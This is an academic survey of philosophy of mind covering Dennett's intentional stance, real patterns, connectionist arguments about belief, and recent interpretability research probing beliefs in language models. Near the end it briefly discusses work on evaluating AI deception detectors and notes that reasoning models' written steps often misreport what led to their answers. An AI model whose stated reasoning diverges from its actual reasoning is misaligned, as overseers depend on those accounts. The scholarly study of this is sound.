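Newell's commentary compared the intentional stance with an idea from *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), his lecture to artificial intelligence researchers. He had argued there that we can describe a computer at several levels, for example as circuits or, at the higher symbol level, as a program working on stored data. He proposed a level above these, at which we describe only a system's knowledge and goals. We predict what the system will do by a principle of rationality: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. We don't need to know how it stores or processes its knowledge.

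This is very close to Dennett's rules for predicting a chess computer. It let researchers agree about what a program needed to know even if they disagreed about whether it should store that knowledge as logical formulas or in some other form. Newell also accepted that this kind of prediction is incomplete, as Dennett had noticed, because what a system knows often leaves several actions equally reasonable.

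But Newell called it a level, not a stance. He thought the levels of a computer reflect how the world is and are not just points of view. He also expected to find a system of symbols beneath the knowledge level, which put him nearer to Fodor about what is inside. Dennett had discussed the idea two years before the exchange in *Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?*, a commentary on Newell. For a program, the difference between a stance and a level hardly matters in practice, because its designers decide what it should know and then write the code that gives it that knowledge. Nobody wrote the code for John, so we can't tell whether there are symbols underneath from how well we can predict him from what he knows.

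Dennett also recommended the stance to people who study animals. A researcher can rank the possible explanations of a monkey's alarm call by how much thought they require, from wanting the others to believe something down to a reflex, which Dennett called zero-order intentionality. The researcher can then work out which observations would count against each explanation. For example, if a monkey calls as often when it is alone, it is probably not trying to tell anyone anything. In his 1988 reply, as Bennett quotes it, Dennett accepted that behaviour that seems to require beliefs and desires sometimes turns out to have "a deflated interpretation".

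Dennett admits that a very simple mechanism counts against ascribing beliefs, which looks inconsistent with the claim that a system's innards do not matter. He could answer that an animal with such a mechanism would soon behave stupidly in new situations, so the intentional stance would not predict its behaviour reliably. The mechanism would be evidence about the pattern in the animal's behaviour, and whether the animal has beliefs would still depend on that pattern. This answer works for a monkey with a reflex, but not for Block's machine, which never behaves stupidly.

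Dennett claimed that evolutionary biologists use the stance too. Many are adaptationists, who assume that an organism's traits are mostly well designed for its way of life, much as we assume that people are mostly rational. Ron Amundson's commentary, *Logical adaptationism* (1988), discussed this side of the book, and Ringen returned to it in 1993. Ringen discussed snails infested by a parasite that castrates them, and held that biologists can predict the best response to the parasite and expect it to evolve. Dennett disagreed, arguing that the snails might evolve that response, die out and take the parasite with them, or continue indefinitely with it in a half-stable arrangement. He thought that biologists can work out the reasons for a design only once it exists, and he told them not to despise hindsight, since "it's the only sort of sight we can ever count on having".

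This is sensible advice about snails, but it does not fit easily with the rest of his theory. Dennett had denied that a lectern "wants" to stay where it is, since we learn nothing new about it by using the stance. If biologists use the stance only to make sense of what has already evolved, they need some other reason to think they have found a purpose rather than invented one.

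## What makes a pattern in behaviour real?

Dennett needed a way to distinguish patterns that observers find from patterns they make up. Without it, he had no good answer to Stich, who thought we must either accept beliefs as inner states or deny that there are any. Dennett gave his fullest account of his middle position in *Real Patterns*. He tried to show there that a similar view is correct for some much simpler patterns, and so might be correct for beliefs, though he didn't claim to prove that it is.

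### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six small pictures, frames A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which produced five black squares with gaps between them. Dennett called this pattern bar code. The program also added varying amounts of random noise. Frame D is almost perfect, frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, and F looks completely random.

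You can send someone an exact copy of any frame, even one with no pattern, by describing it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett called this description the bit map. For frame D, you could send a much shorter message saying that it is bar code except at dots 57, 88 and a few others. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counted data as random if no description of them is shorter than the bit map. The data contain a real pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

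The name "F" works as an even shorter description of frame F only if the receiver already has the six frames. A system with a name for every possible frame would need 2<sup>900</sup> names, and most of them would be about as long as the bit map.

Dennett didn't work out how much shorter the other descriptions are, but we can estimate it. If each dot has a probability *p* of being the wrong colour, the most efficient list of corrections takes about 900 × H(*p*) bits on average. H is the binary entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

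H(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

| Wrong dots | Bits for the corrections | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The message also needs a few bits to describe bar code itself. So bar code is a real pattern in frames A and C, but it saves less than a fifth of the bits. It saves nothing in frame F, so Dennett concluded that F does not contain the pattern, even though the same program produced all three frames.

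These savings depend on a code that uses the fact that three dots in four are right. A list of the 225 or so wrong dots in frame A would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map, because each dot's number takes about ten bits. Most people who can see the bars could not devise a code that saves bits, but Dennett's criterion requires only that one exist.

### A chess player made of squares

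Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick of a clock, each cell follows the same rule:

- If exactly two of its neighbours are on, it stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, it turns on or stays on.
- Otherwise, it turns off or stays off.

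Suppose three cells in a row are on and all the cells around them are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have one each, so they turn off. The cells just above and below the middle one have three each, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

An arrangement of five cells called a glider reappears every four ticks, one cell further down and one cell to the right, so it seems to crawl across the grid. No cell moves, because cells can only turn on and off. But someone who talks about gliders can quickly predict, for example, that a glider will run into an "eater", another arrangement, which will destroy it in four ticks and then repair itself. Like the laws of folk psychology, these predictions need hedges, because stray cells can break a glider or an eater.

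Such parts can in principle form a universal computer, which can play chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a universal computer that could also reproduce itself would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. Dennett imagined such a computer playing chess against itself. If you worked out which arrangements of cells stood for which moves, you could predict what it would do next by looking for White's best move. Otherwise, you would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Your prediction could be wrong, since the program might play badly or debris might wreck the machine.

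Nothing in this world is hidden, and its physics is a single rule with no exceptions. But someone who calculated every cell correctly could still miss the chess game, as the Martians missed the stockbroker's order.

### What does Ella really believe?

Dennett thought that two people could find different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot in a long series. Jones bets on a bar code pattern and accepts that he will often lose. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. But his predictions take much more work. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his method is so easy that he can make more bets.

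If Jones is wrong 25 per cent of the time, he needs 730 bits of corrections for every 900 dots, while Brown needs 258. Brown's pattern takes longer to describe, but he describes it only once, so over a long enough series his total description will be shorter, though Jones's will be easier to use. Both descriptions are shorter than the bit map, so Dennett's criterion gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

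Dennett then applied this to people. Brown and Jones have rival interpretations of Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does decide to, Brown seems to have been right about her. But Brown has also made mistakes, such as wrongly predicting whether she would choose steak or lobster. Suppose each man is right in some of the cases where they disagree, and neither can find a pattern in the results that would help him improve. Dennett held that there might then be no further fact about which of them had described Ella's real beliefs.

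Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thought this comparison made the problem look too easy. Converting a weather forecast from one scale to the other doesn't change what it predicts, but Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live.

A realist might reply that something in Ella's brain must have been leading her towards suicide, and that this made Brown right. Dennett accepted that a close enough look would have favoured Brown, at least in the last few seconds. But he pointed out that anyone who looks that closely has left the intentional stance. This doesn't fully answer the realist, who thinks we should leave that stance to find out what Ella believes. Dennett could add that the details show what Ella was about to do, not that the rest of Brown's interpretation was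 correct.

Someone who knew both men's records could also combine their predictions, by betting with them when they agreed and giving even odds when they didn't. She might do better than either of them. But she would be treating the disputed beliefs as unsettled, which is close to Dennett's own view of them.

Dennett thought some interpretations were better than others. Suppose someone insists that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded, because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then adds another story to explain why she had that fantasy. We can reject an interpretation that needs more and more stories like this.

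### Five views of the same pattern

Dennett used patterns to rank five views of belief, from the most realist to the least:

1. Fodor's "industrial-strength" realism: the pattern in behaviour comes from a purer pattern of sentences in the brain.
2. Davidson's regular realism: the pattern is in behaviour, and rival interpretations are different ways of describing the same facts.
3. Dennett's mild realism: the pattern is in behaviour, but rival interpretations can really conflict without either being wrong.
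4. Rorty's view, which Dennett called milder than mild: the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who see it.
5. Churchland's eliminativism: there are no beliefs, although talking about them has been very useful for prediction.

Against Rorty, Dennett argued that folk psychology is more than a popular game whose players agree with one another. Astrologers agree too, but nobody has become rich by betting on the patterns they claim to find. Against Churchland, he argued that a neuroscientific description might be more accurate but so close to the bit map that hardly anyone would want to use it.

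To answer Fodor, Dennett printed more frames. His first program drew an exact bar code and then added noise. Fodor thinks of belief this way, with definite sentences in the brain and accidents that blur their effects on behaviour. The second program instead scattered black dots, most thickly around five positions in each row and more thinly between them, which gave blurred bands. It then repeatedly placed a small window at random and changed the dots inside it to the majority colour. The bands gradually developed edges and came to look like bar code.

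Dennett and Churchland suspected that our beliefs become sharply defined in a similar way, when we put them into words. If so, their apparent precision is poor evidence for inner sentences. But Dennett admitted that Fodor's explanation might be right. We can tell the two kinds of frame apart by looking closely, because the edges in the second kind are more often a dot or so out of place. Psychologists might likewise find evidence about which kind of process produces our behaviour.

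The distinction between a pattern and what produces it also helps Dennett explain how beliefs could be real when the navigators' sphere of stars is not. By his criterion, the regular motion of the stars across the sky is a real pattern, and ancient astronomers were wrong about what produced it. Beliefs are real whatever neuroscientists discover if they are like the motion, but they may not be if they are like the sphere. Stich could fairly reply that reports of belief seem to be about what produces behaviour.

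### Does a pattern need an observer?

Haugeland complained that Dennett was using two notions of a pattern. One is something an observer can recognise, and the other is a mathematical property of the data that doesn't depend on any observer. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) replied that the two always go together, because any non-random series has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if the only such observer is the whole universe.

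The universe seems unnecessary here, since the mathematical definition already makes patterns objective. Which patterns an observer notices depends on the observer. If we rewrote frame B in hexadecimal, a notation with sixteen digits, we could no longer see the bars, but a shorter description would still exist. Similarly, expert chess players can remember a position from a real game at a glance but are much worse at remembering pieces placed at random.

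The length of a description also depends on the language we use. But mathematicians have shown that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, however much data there is. That difference could matter when we describe 900 dots, but it would hardly matter when we describe a lifetime of behaviour.

Dennett used "recognition" to mean only that an observer can respond differently to different things. Haugeland used the word in a richer sense, in which someone who recognises a thing can be mistaken about it. That requires a standard for getting it right, which he thought came from the larger pattern.

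Haugeland also argued that if every recognisable pattern is an arrangement of elements, we would have to recognise the elements first. Dennett denied this, arguing that you can recognise the word "boat" from a distance before you make out the "b", even though only that letter distinguishes it from "coat". But he admitted that he had sometimes confused the reality of a pattern with the reality of its elements. He also conceded that calling his view mild realism had been a tactical mistake, and that he had been unfair to Rorty.

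### Can a pattern cause anything?

Some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought Dennett's account implied that beliefs have no effects. He replied in a footnote with the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will understand it. Changing its colour or typeface makes less difference than changing what passers-by take it to mean. So we can test whether beliefs affect behaviour by changing what people believe and seeing what they do.

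Dennett went too far when he added that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has thereby discovered a causal power. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. His own test rules out a causal power here, because moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

A harder problem is that John's trip to the store is part of the pattern that is supposed to be his belief. In the frames, the program makes the eleventh dot white, not the pattern bar code. It is just as odd to say that a pattern in John's behaviour caused one part of that pattern. Dennett can still say that John would have stayed at home if someone had persuaded him that the store had no milk. This is often all we mean when we say that he went because of what he believed. Fodor also wanted a distinct inner state that caused the trip.

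### Too many patterns

Suppose a fair coin happens to alternate between heads and tails for twenty tosses. "Heads then tails, ten times" is a short description, so the sequence seems to contain a real pattern by Dennett's definition, but the pattern won't help anyone predict the next toss. Dennett's stories about betting suggest that he wanted real patterns to support predictions, but his definition doesn't require this.

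Don Ross tried to correct this. In *Rainforest Realism* (2000), he developed Dennett's idea into a general theory of what exists. He and James Ladyman gave a stricter definition in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, which McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes. It has two main requirements:

1. The pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases beyond those already observed.
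2. It must encode information with less "logical depth" than the bit map, which means roughly that recovering the data takes less computation. There must also be no other real pattern of lower logical depth from which one could make the same predictions.

The coin fails the first requirement. Beliefs seem to do well on the second, because predicting John's behaviour from the physics of his body would take far more computation than predicting it from what he wants.

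McAllister argues that no such definition can separate real patterns from bogus ones. We can subtract any pattern from a set of data and call the remainder noise, so every set of data contains every pattern at some level of noise. Scientists often find several useful patterns in the same data. For example, the surface of the sea bulges by about twenty kilometres at the equator because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of differences in gravity, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. McAllister thinks that Ladyman and Ross's second requirement would allow only one of these patterns to be real.

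McAllister also points out that whether a pattern shortens a description depends on everything else that affected the data. If the other causes change, a pattern that has a cause may no longer shorten the description. Dennett accepted this consequence when he said that frame F contains no bar code. McAllister concludes that all patterns are equally real, because everything in the data must have come from something in the world.

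If McAllister is right, beliefs are real, but so are the patterns that astrologers see. Dennett wanted to distinguish folk psychology from astrology, and he has a better way to do so than McAllister allows. McAllister objects that any limit on how much noise a real pattern can have would be arbitrary. A limit of 10 or 25 per cent would be, but the point at which a pattern predicts no better than chance is not. For the frames, this point is 50 per cent noise, where describing a frame as bar code with errors is no shorter than listing every dot. As far as anyone knows, folk psychology predicts better than chance and astrology doesn't.

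### From movements to beliefs

Everyone agrees about which dots in a frame are black, but Brown and Jones have no such neutral bit map of Ella to compare their descriptions with. When Dennett drew her as a pattern of dots, he explained that the dots stood for beliefs and other attitudes, not for her movements or brain cells, and Brown and Jones disagree about some of those beliefs. If we start from Ella's movements instead, we need rules for getting from movements to beliefs, and Dennett said little about what these rules might be. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, complains that Dennett systematically avoided explaining how the intentional level is related to more physical ones, and that his notion of a pattern is too weak to support realism.

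The same problem arises for the chess player in the Game of Life. We can interpret its cells as playing chess only if we use a scheme that pairs arrangements of cells with moves. If we allow any scheme, we can find a game of chess in almost anything that changes. For example, we could list the successive states of a cloud and write a move from a famous game beside each one. But the list would have to be as long as the game, and we couldn't use it to predict the next move.

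*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a criterion that would exclude the cloud, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern. The paper argues that when a system clearly has the pattern, a short program can work out the interpretation. The chess player would probably pass, because its parts represent the board in the same way throughout the game. Nobody has written a program that works out John's beliefs from his movements or his brain, so we don't know how long it would have to be.

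## Do neural networks store separate beliefs?

Nobody can yet tell from examining John's brain whether it contains a separate state for his belief about the milk. But researchers can read every number in an artificial neural network, so we can use these networks to test some claims about what goes on inside a believer.

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a numerical activation, which it calculates from the activations of the units that feed into it. Each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one unit affects the next, and a unit may also have a bias, a number that it adds to its total input. To use the network, we set the activations of its input units. Activity then passes through "hidden" units in the middle to the output units, where we read off the answer. A learning procedure compares the network's answers with the correct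 ones and adjusts the weights and biases until the answers are good enough, without anyone writing rules for the network to follow.

### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain networks of this kind, there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether it does. Their argument starts from three things we ordinarily assume about beliefs, which they called propositional modularity:

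- Beliefs are discrete. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- Beliefs have content, and we generalise about them by their content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- Beliefs act separately. One belief can help to cause a thought or action while another does nothing.

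Their example of beliefs acting separately is Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether he used one or both, even though he would have reached the same conclusion either way.

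Ramsey and his colleagues then built a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills" and "Fish have fleas". They coded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for the feature. Training stopped when the network's output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

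If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights and five biases. These 73 numbers store the answers to all 16 sentences, but no group of them stores only the fact that dogs have fur. According to Ramsey and colleagues, it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's stored information about cats' paws helped produce its answer about dogs.

They also trained a second network, Network B, on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no one could identify any of the differences as the extra belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but their weights and units share no feature that a connectionist could use to state a law about networks that store it. Fodor had suggested this way of putting the point. He could welcome the argument, because someone who is sure that people have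 beliefs can conclude from it that human memory does not work like Network A.

Some critics thought such small networks showed nothing about human memory. Dennett doubted that anyone could train one to recognise thousands of propositions. Others claimed the networks could not go beyond their training, but Network A correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set. Ramsey and his colleagues added that their claim was conditional, so it would hold even if such networks were poor models of memory.

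A more serious limitation is that Network A judges sentences one at a time and never infers one from another, so it can't make an inference like Clouseau's. The example shows that a network can store many facts in the same weights, but it doesn't show that a network that reasons couldn't use one fact without the others.

### Could the beliefs be somewhere else?

Several people suggested looking for the beliefs in the network's activations. Each sentence Network A receives, such as "Dogs have fur", produces its own pattern of values in the hidden units. Ramsey and his colleagues replied that beliefs last too long to be activation patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing a sentence, and the network can have only one at a time.

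Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that a belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which lasts as long as the weights do. The reply was that these dispositions are not separate causes. Because the dispositions concerning the train and the hotel depend on the same weights, we can't say that the first contributed to an inference and the second didn't.

These replies are less damaging to Fodor's view than to our everyday picture of memory. By 1987 he required an inner sentence only when an attitude is part of a train of thought. An activation pattern could serve as that sentence, since the sentence needs to last only as long as the thought.

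Ramsey and his colleagues conceded that a network might have a hidden method of storing propositions separately, and that discovering such a method would seriously undermine their argument. They compared this to a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory so that nobody looking at the memory could locate the sentence. Someone who understood the system could still delete that sentence without affecting the rest. They thought it was up to their critics to show that networks were likely to store propositions this way.

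Other philosophers doubted that belief requires separate inner states. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, argues that connectionism can't refute common sense if common sense requires only that something in the head make our talk of separate beliefs true, however it is organised internally. Connectionism might refute common sense if common sense also requires the brain itself to work with sentence-like symbols, but Bogdan sees no good evidence that ordinary people assume this. Egan similarly points out that nobody concludes there are no tables, even though quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday view of tables and chairs.

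Bogdan is right that we have few common-sense views about symbols. But we do assume that Clouseau used one belief or the other, and if he did, something in his head must make it true that he used that one and not the other. This is a real requirement, even if many kinds of brain could meet it.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks could not explain why thought is systematic. Suppose a network has one unit that stands for John's loving Mary and another that stands for Mary's loving John. A connectionist could just as easily have built it with only one of them. Connectionism therefore doesn't explain why people who can have one of these thoughts can also have the other.

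The connectionist could instead build a network whose representations have parts that stand for John, Mary and loving, and whose processes respond to how those parts are arranged. This network would be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it would simply be an unusual way of implementing a language of thought. Connectionism would explain how the brain carries out thinking, much as electronics explains how a computer runs a program, and Fodor's theory would still explain the thinking itself.

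Ramsey and his colleagues had to exclude networks of this second kind, which would contain separate beliefs, so they limited their argument to networks that compete with traditional theories of thinking. They explained this competition with a comparison from the connectionist Paul Smolensky, who thought connectionist models relate to traditional ones roughly as quantum mechanics relates to classical mechanics. Classical mechanics is a good approximation, but quantum mechanics is more accurate and covers more cases. On this view, human thought could be approximately systematic without any inner symbols that follow exact rules.

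This is a good reply to the charge that networks merely implement a language of thought, but it does not help eliminativism. Physicists plausibly kept the same objects when they moved to quantum mechanics and only described them better, as Ramsey and colleagues noticed. They preferred to compare belief with caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought heat consisted of and later decided did not exist.

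Another connectionist reply, from 1986, was that people solve hard, abstract problems by making physical symbols and manipulating them. Someone doing a long multiplication on paper, for example, needs to recognise only one small step at a time. This may be true of arithmetic and formal logic, but it does not explain why people's thoughts are systematic even when they write nothing down.

Some evidence on this question now comes from language models, very large networks trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations. One probe identified names, another identified countries, and a third detected which name went with which country. Together they could recover the proposition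 that Greg lives in Italy. The model seems to link the name to the country by giving their representations matching values in one part of the space of possible activations.

So a trained network can have representations that combine, even if nobody designed it to. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that these representations are a language of thought after all. They could also object that nothing about networks guaranteed this result. But a network trained to predict text will do better if it keeps track of who lives where, which seems a reasonable explanation of why it learned to.

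### Reading truth from activations

To decide whether a language model has beliefs, researchers have often started by looking for an internal difference between true and false sentences. As the model processes a text, each word or part of a word has a long list of numbers attached to it, which the model updates in a series of layers. A probe takes this list from one layer and estimates the probability that the sentence is true. The simplest kind calculates:

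*s* = *w* · (*h* − μ)

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

Here *h* is the model's list of numbers for the sentence, μ is the average list over the training sentences, and *w* is a list of weights researchers find by training the probe. The product multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. Moving *h* in the direction of *w* raises *p*, so researchers call *w* a truth direction.

Early probes were less reliable than they first appeared. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported probes with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall that when they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences.

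Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined this more systematically in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, training probes at every layer of four models with about two to nine billion parameters. They used nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half true and half false, and kept 30 per cent of each set for testing. Six sets were about cities, ranging from "The city of Paris is in France" to statements that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. The other three contained sums with one, two or three operations.

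They measured how well a probe's scores separated true statements from false ones. On their scale, 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe gets everything backwards. Most of the results they discuss in detail come from a version of Meta's Llama with 32 layers. A probe trained on simple sentences about cities was nearly perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer on. But in layers 4 to 10 it scored about 0 on negated sentences, as if its scores depended only on whether the city was in the country named, regardless of the word "not". In the middle layers it worked well on both kinds of sentence.

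Counting was harder. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore carried information about whether the longer statements were true, but in a different direction from the one the two-city probe had learned.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple sentence about cities, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. They took their readings at the punctuation mark that ended the prompt, so they replaced that mark to check that it hadn't caused the change, and got consistent results. With instructions of this kind, a probe trained only on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 separated true from false sentences about cities almost perfectly.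 That is hard to explain unless the model represents the truth of sums and of sentences about cities in a similar way.

Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their harder statements were also longer, that the models may encode truth in ways these probes can't detect, and that larger models may work differently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every language model has a truth direction.

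Even a perfect truth direction would not show that a model stores its beliefs separately, because many sentences would share that single feature, like the tick a reader puts beside every sentence she agrees with. The feature appears only when the model processes a sentence, so it is more like a judgment than a lasting belief.

### Decoding information and using it

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. For example, anyone who knows the code can tell from Network A's first eight input values whether a sentence is about dogs, but this doesn't show that the network has a belief about which animal the sentence describes. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change its representation of that information and see what else changes. Poulis and colleagues did not do this, and they left the relation between truth directions and the models' outputs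 to later work.

Herrmann and Levinstein include use among four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as belief-like:

1. Accuracy: what we decode is mostly true, on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
2. Coherence: it is reasonably consistent when we negate, combine or rephrase sentences.
3. Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across different subjects.
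4. Use: the model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, to decide what to write.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and none is enough alone. For example, a representation that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent and accurate on well-known facts. Based on the 2026 study, the Llama model does well on accuracy and coherence for simple statements about cities, but less well on uniformity.

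Uniformity is the least convincing condition. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it partly because it makes beliefs easier to find, and they allow that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way. It seems odd to deny that such a model has beliefs just because we would need several probes to find them.

They illustrate use with an imaginary experiment. Someone who wants to save money asks a model whether to buy a $50 record player or a similar one for $75, and it recommends the $50 player because it is cheaper. Suppose researchers then shift the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 player because that one is "cheaper", this is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice. In a real 2023 experiment, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and altered the activations that seemed to encode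 truth, to see whether its answers got worse. But a model could use a representation to answer questions about truth without using it to give shopping advice.

Board games make it easier to test whether a network uses its representations, because we know what a good player has to keep track of. Chalmers describes a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, then used probes to find which squares it represented as black, white or empty. When they changed the activations for a square from black to white, the network's moves became more appropriate to a board with a white piece there.

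This is much closer to what Ramsey and his colleagues thought was missing from Network A. The representation of a square has content, and changing it affects what the network does. Fodor had said that a chess program must represent board positions, and this network seems to do something similar for Othello, although nobody programmed it to. But these representations concern only the current position, so they don't show that the network stores lasting beliefs separately.

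### Changing a single fact

Lasting beliefs would have to be in the weights. In 2022 Meng and colleagues tried to find where the language model GPT-J represents the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer did, and restored the original activations in different places to see which would bring "Paris" back. Apart from activations just before the output, those in a middle layer had the largest effect.

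Researchers can then adjust the weights in that layer until the model answers "Rome". The edited model will also advise someone who wants to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, so the edit changes more than that one answer. This looks like evidence against the claim that nobody could pick out a single belief in a network's weights.

However, the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person who believed the tower was in Rome could. The case resembles Dennett's story of the surgeon who tries to implant in Tom the belief that he has a brother in Cleveland, because the new "belief" has some of the right effects but not enough of them. The edit may also override the old information without removing it. To show that the weights store beliefs separately, researchers would need to remove one belief and find that the model had lost it however they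 phrased the question, while its other beliefs stayed the same.

### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers proposes that researchers interpret AI systems by their propositional attitudes, not just by the concepts active in them. If a system's representations of *kill* and *humans* are both active, we don't know whether it represents that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even when we know which proposition it represents, we need to know whether it treats that proposition as a goal, a belief or a mere supposition.

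Chalmers suggests "thought logging" as a long-term aim. Such a system would use facts about how an AI works, and perhaps about its surroundings, to list the AI's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. Because a system may have infinitely many dormant beliefs, he would accept a log that covers only active ones.

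He finds that no current method can produce such a log. Probes have to be trained for particular propositions, and they don't obviously work for goals. Another method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent a model's activations with a small number of features. In 2024 researchers applied one to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at any time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in Claude, it kept talking about the bridge. But most such features are more like concepts than propositions. Reasoning models write out their steps in sentences, but these are often an inaccurate account of what led to the answer.

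Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) are more doubtful in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that it is hard to say what current language models believe, and that there may sometimes be no definite answer. A prompt can apparently change a model's beliefs, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be honest both times. We might therefore learn little from a log of its thoughts in one conversation about what it believes in the next.

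Chalmers also avoids some of the old dispute by defining attitudes more broadly. He counts a thermostat as having a goal and representing the temperature, even if it has no mind. He denies that his project requires a language of thought, and he thinks a connectionist system can have attitudes even if it isn't built around them. Every line in a thought log could therefore be true even if the system has no separate inner state for each line.

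But he would also like the log to record reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. A log of Clouseau's thoughts would then have to show whether he used his belief about the hotel or the one about the train. Researchers could try this with a language model by giving it both facts and then altering its representation of one of them. If its conclusion changed, it must have been using that fact. If its conclusion stayed the same, they would still have to find out whether it had never used the altered fact or had switched to the other one after the change.

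## Are language models believers if belief is what makes behaviour predictable?

We can apply Dennett's criterion for belief to a language model without looking inside it, by asking how well we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Smith and colleagues adopt a definition of this kind and give an everyday example from programming. Gemini, one of Google's models, gets confused because it "thinks" a project uses one software tool when the project uses another. The programmer names the right tool in the prompt and expects the confusion to stop.

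She couldn't have predicted this from the physical or the design stance, because she doesn't know how the model's weights produce its mistakes. But Dennett also required the predictions to be numerous and reliable. Researchers disagree about whether predictions about language models meet that standard, and about what would follow if they did.

### Old premises in new arguments

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether things can go well or badly for an AI system, which on some theories depends on whether it has desires. They focus on language agents, programs that give a language model a memory, goals and a way of making plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program records each agent's observations as English sentences in a file, and a language model uses the important ones to plan the agent's day. One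 agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all and asked what they would like to do at the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test such agents against several theories of belief and desire. Dispositionalists hold that to want a party is to be disposed to act in ways that would produce a party if your beliefs were true, and the agent had this disposition. On an interpretationist view like Dennett's, the agent wants a party because little except that goal unites its many conversations. Bennett's unity condition gives the same result. The agent also seems to meet the three conditions in Fodor's *Psychosemantics*: the sentences in its file can be true or false, they affect what it does, and it roughly follows the generalisations of folk psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that its language of thought is English.

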